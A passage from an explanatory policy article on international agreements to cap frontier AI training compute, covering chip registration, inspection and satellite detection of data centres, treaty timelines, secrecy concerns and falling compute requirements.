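Owners could keep their chips. If the US government took them, the Constitution would require it to compensate the owners. China would have to bind its companies too, though its ministries could probably do so without a new law. The two governments could not fulfill the whole promise by themselves, because Taiwan makes most of the advanced chips. As with the missiles in Turkey, the leaders would be promising something that needs a third party's consent. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan accept inspections without formally joining the agreement, as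 it does for its nuclear facilities.

Other proposals would allow much more training. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight of them. Four set no limit, and the others set limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which borrows from the chemical inspectorate, would also require cloud companies to keep usage logs tied to verified customers.

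### Checking chips and data centres

Koopmanschap and Barten divide verification into tracking new chips, finding existing ones and monitoring what the known ones do. The first is the most promising because only a few companies make the essential parts.

Training requires chips to exchange far more data than running a finished model does, and inspectors could use this difference to monitor known chips. If the cables between the chips are slow enough, the chips can run a model for customers but can't train a large one. Inspectors could also rerun some of the work a company declared and compare the results. If they still could not tell what the chips were doing, the draft would require the company to switch them off. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates inspections of data centres as feasible now, but labour-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring.

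Some verification could start before any treaty. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes a way to check where an exported chip is. A trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply proves that the chip is nearby. The paper suggests using export controls to test such methods for later agreements on AI.

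### Would it be too slow?

Seven years is far too long for a technology in which the American lead over China is often less than one year. Under the draft, members would have 120 days to register their chips, but that period would begin only when the agreement took effect, after any delay in the Senate and Congress. According to its appendix, the smallest groups of chips are expected to stay unregistered until the second year, so the 120 days look optimistic.

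Governments could save time by starting with the biggest sites. Under the appendix, they would be expected to register groups of 10,000 H100s or more on the first day and groups of 1,000 by the tenth. Congress could also approve and implement an agreement in a single law, as it does with trade deals. This would avoid a gap like the eighteen months that followed ratification of the chemical treaty. Another shortcut, based on the ozone case, would be to give a regulator the power before there is a treaty. The bills now before Congress could do part of this. But no procedure would help if the industry fought the law as the drug companies fought biological inspections.

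*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) questions the urgency of a treaty. It finds that the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* makes a much fuller case for the danger of AI than for a treaty now. A legislator who accepted the danger could still prefer domestic rules or a later treaty.

### Could companies and governments keep secrets?

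A dishonest inspector could copy a model's weights, so the draft would forbid inspectors from removing data or storage devices. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* suggests a lighter check: inspectors would visit only the largest sites and examine randomly chosen chips for signs that anyone has tampered with remote monitors. Companies would probably want the same right to compensation that chemical firms have, although money could not undo the theft of a model.

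Hidden data centres are a harder problem. Koopmanschap and Barten find that satellites can reliably spot sites with about 10,000 H100s or more, because of their large cooling equipment. One program that searched satellite images found every site above that size in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. Yet by the draft agreement's figures, a site with 1,000 H100s, too small for satellites to spot reliably, could reach the agreement's limit of 10²⁴ operations in 12 days.

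A higher limit would be much easier to enforce. Reaching 10²⁷ operations would take more than three years on 10,000 H100s. A violator who wanted to finish in about four months would need 100,000 of them, which would be difficult to hide. But that limit would also permit far more capable models, so negotiators would have to give up some strictness to get a rule they could check.

The defenders' best reply is that sales records, whistleblowers and interviews can lead inspectors to smaller sites, so they don't have to find every site from the air. Using only public information, researchers at Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to their owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think that much of the rest is also traceable, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for. If inspectors tracked all new chips, any hidden stock would also wear out, since AI chips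 usually last only a few years. Barnett and Scher add that early tracking would make secret data centres less likely.

### What if training needs fewer chips?

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take less than 10²² in a little over four years. Anyone with 16 H100s could then train it in about a week without notifying an inspector. Lowering the limit would eventually mean monitoring home computers, which they consider unacceptable.

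They propose banning research into more efficient methods. They argue that this is practical because the leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 researchers, and governments could interview them and track their jobs. Neither the chemical nor the ozone treaty went nearly so far, and the 1998 act keeps most research data away from inspectors. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) concedes that checks on monitored chips can't stop a government from developing new methods in a small secret data centre, though they would make it harder to apply those methods in the large ones.

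AI systems can now do some of that research too. When Scher and colleagues wrote the draft, it was not obvious to them that existing models could speed up AI development much by themselves. A year later, METR attributed much of Anthropic's faster progress to AI. Inspectors would therefore have to check whether companies are training new models and also what finished models are working on. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the second task is much harder.

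Any limit on computing will probably weaken with time, so governments might do better to treat it as temporary. The draft has no end date, and a country that wanted to leave would have to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large groups of chips. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) recommends a fixed period, during which a new organisation would work out when development could safely resume. Finke would also let a country leave in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long. A longer wait could let a country outside the agreement catch up before the members were free to respond.
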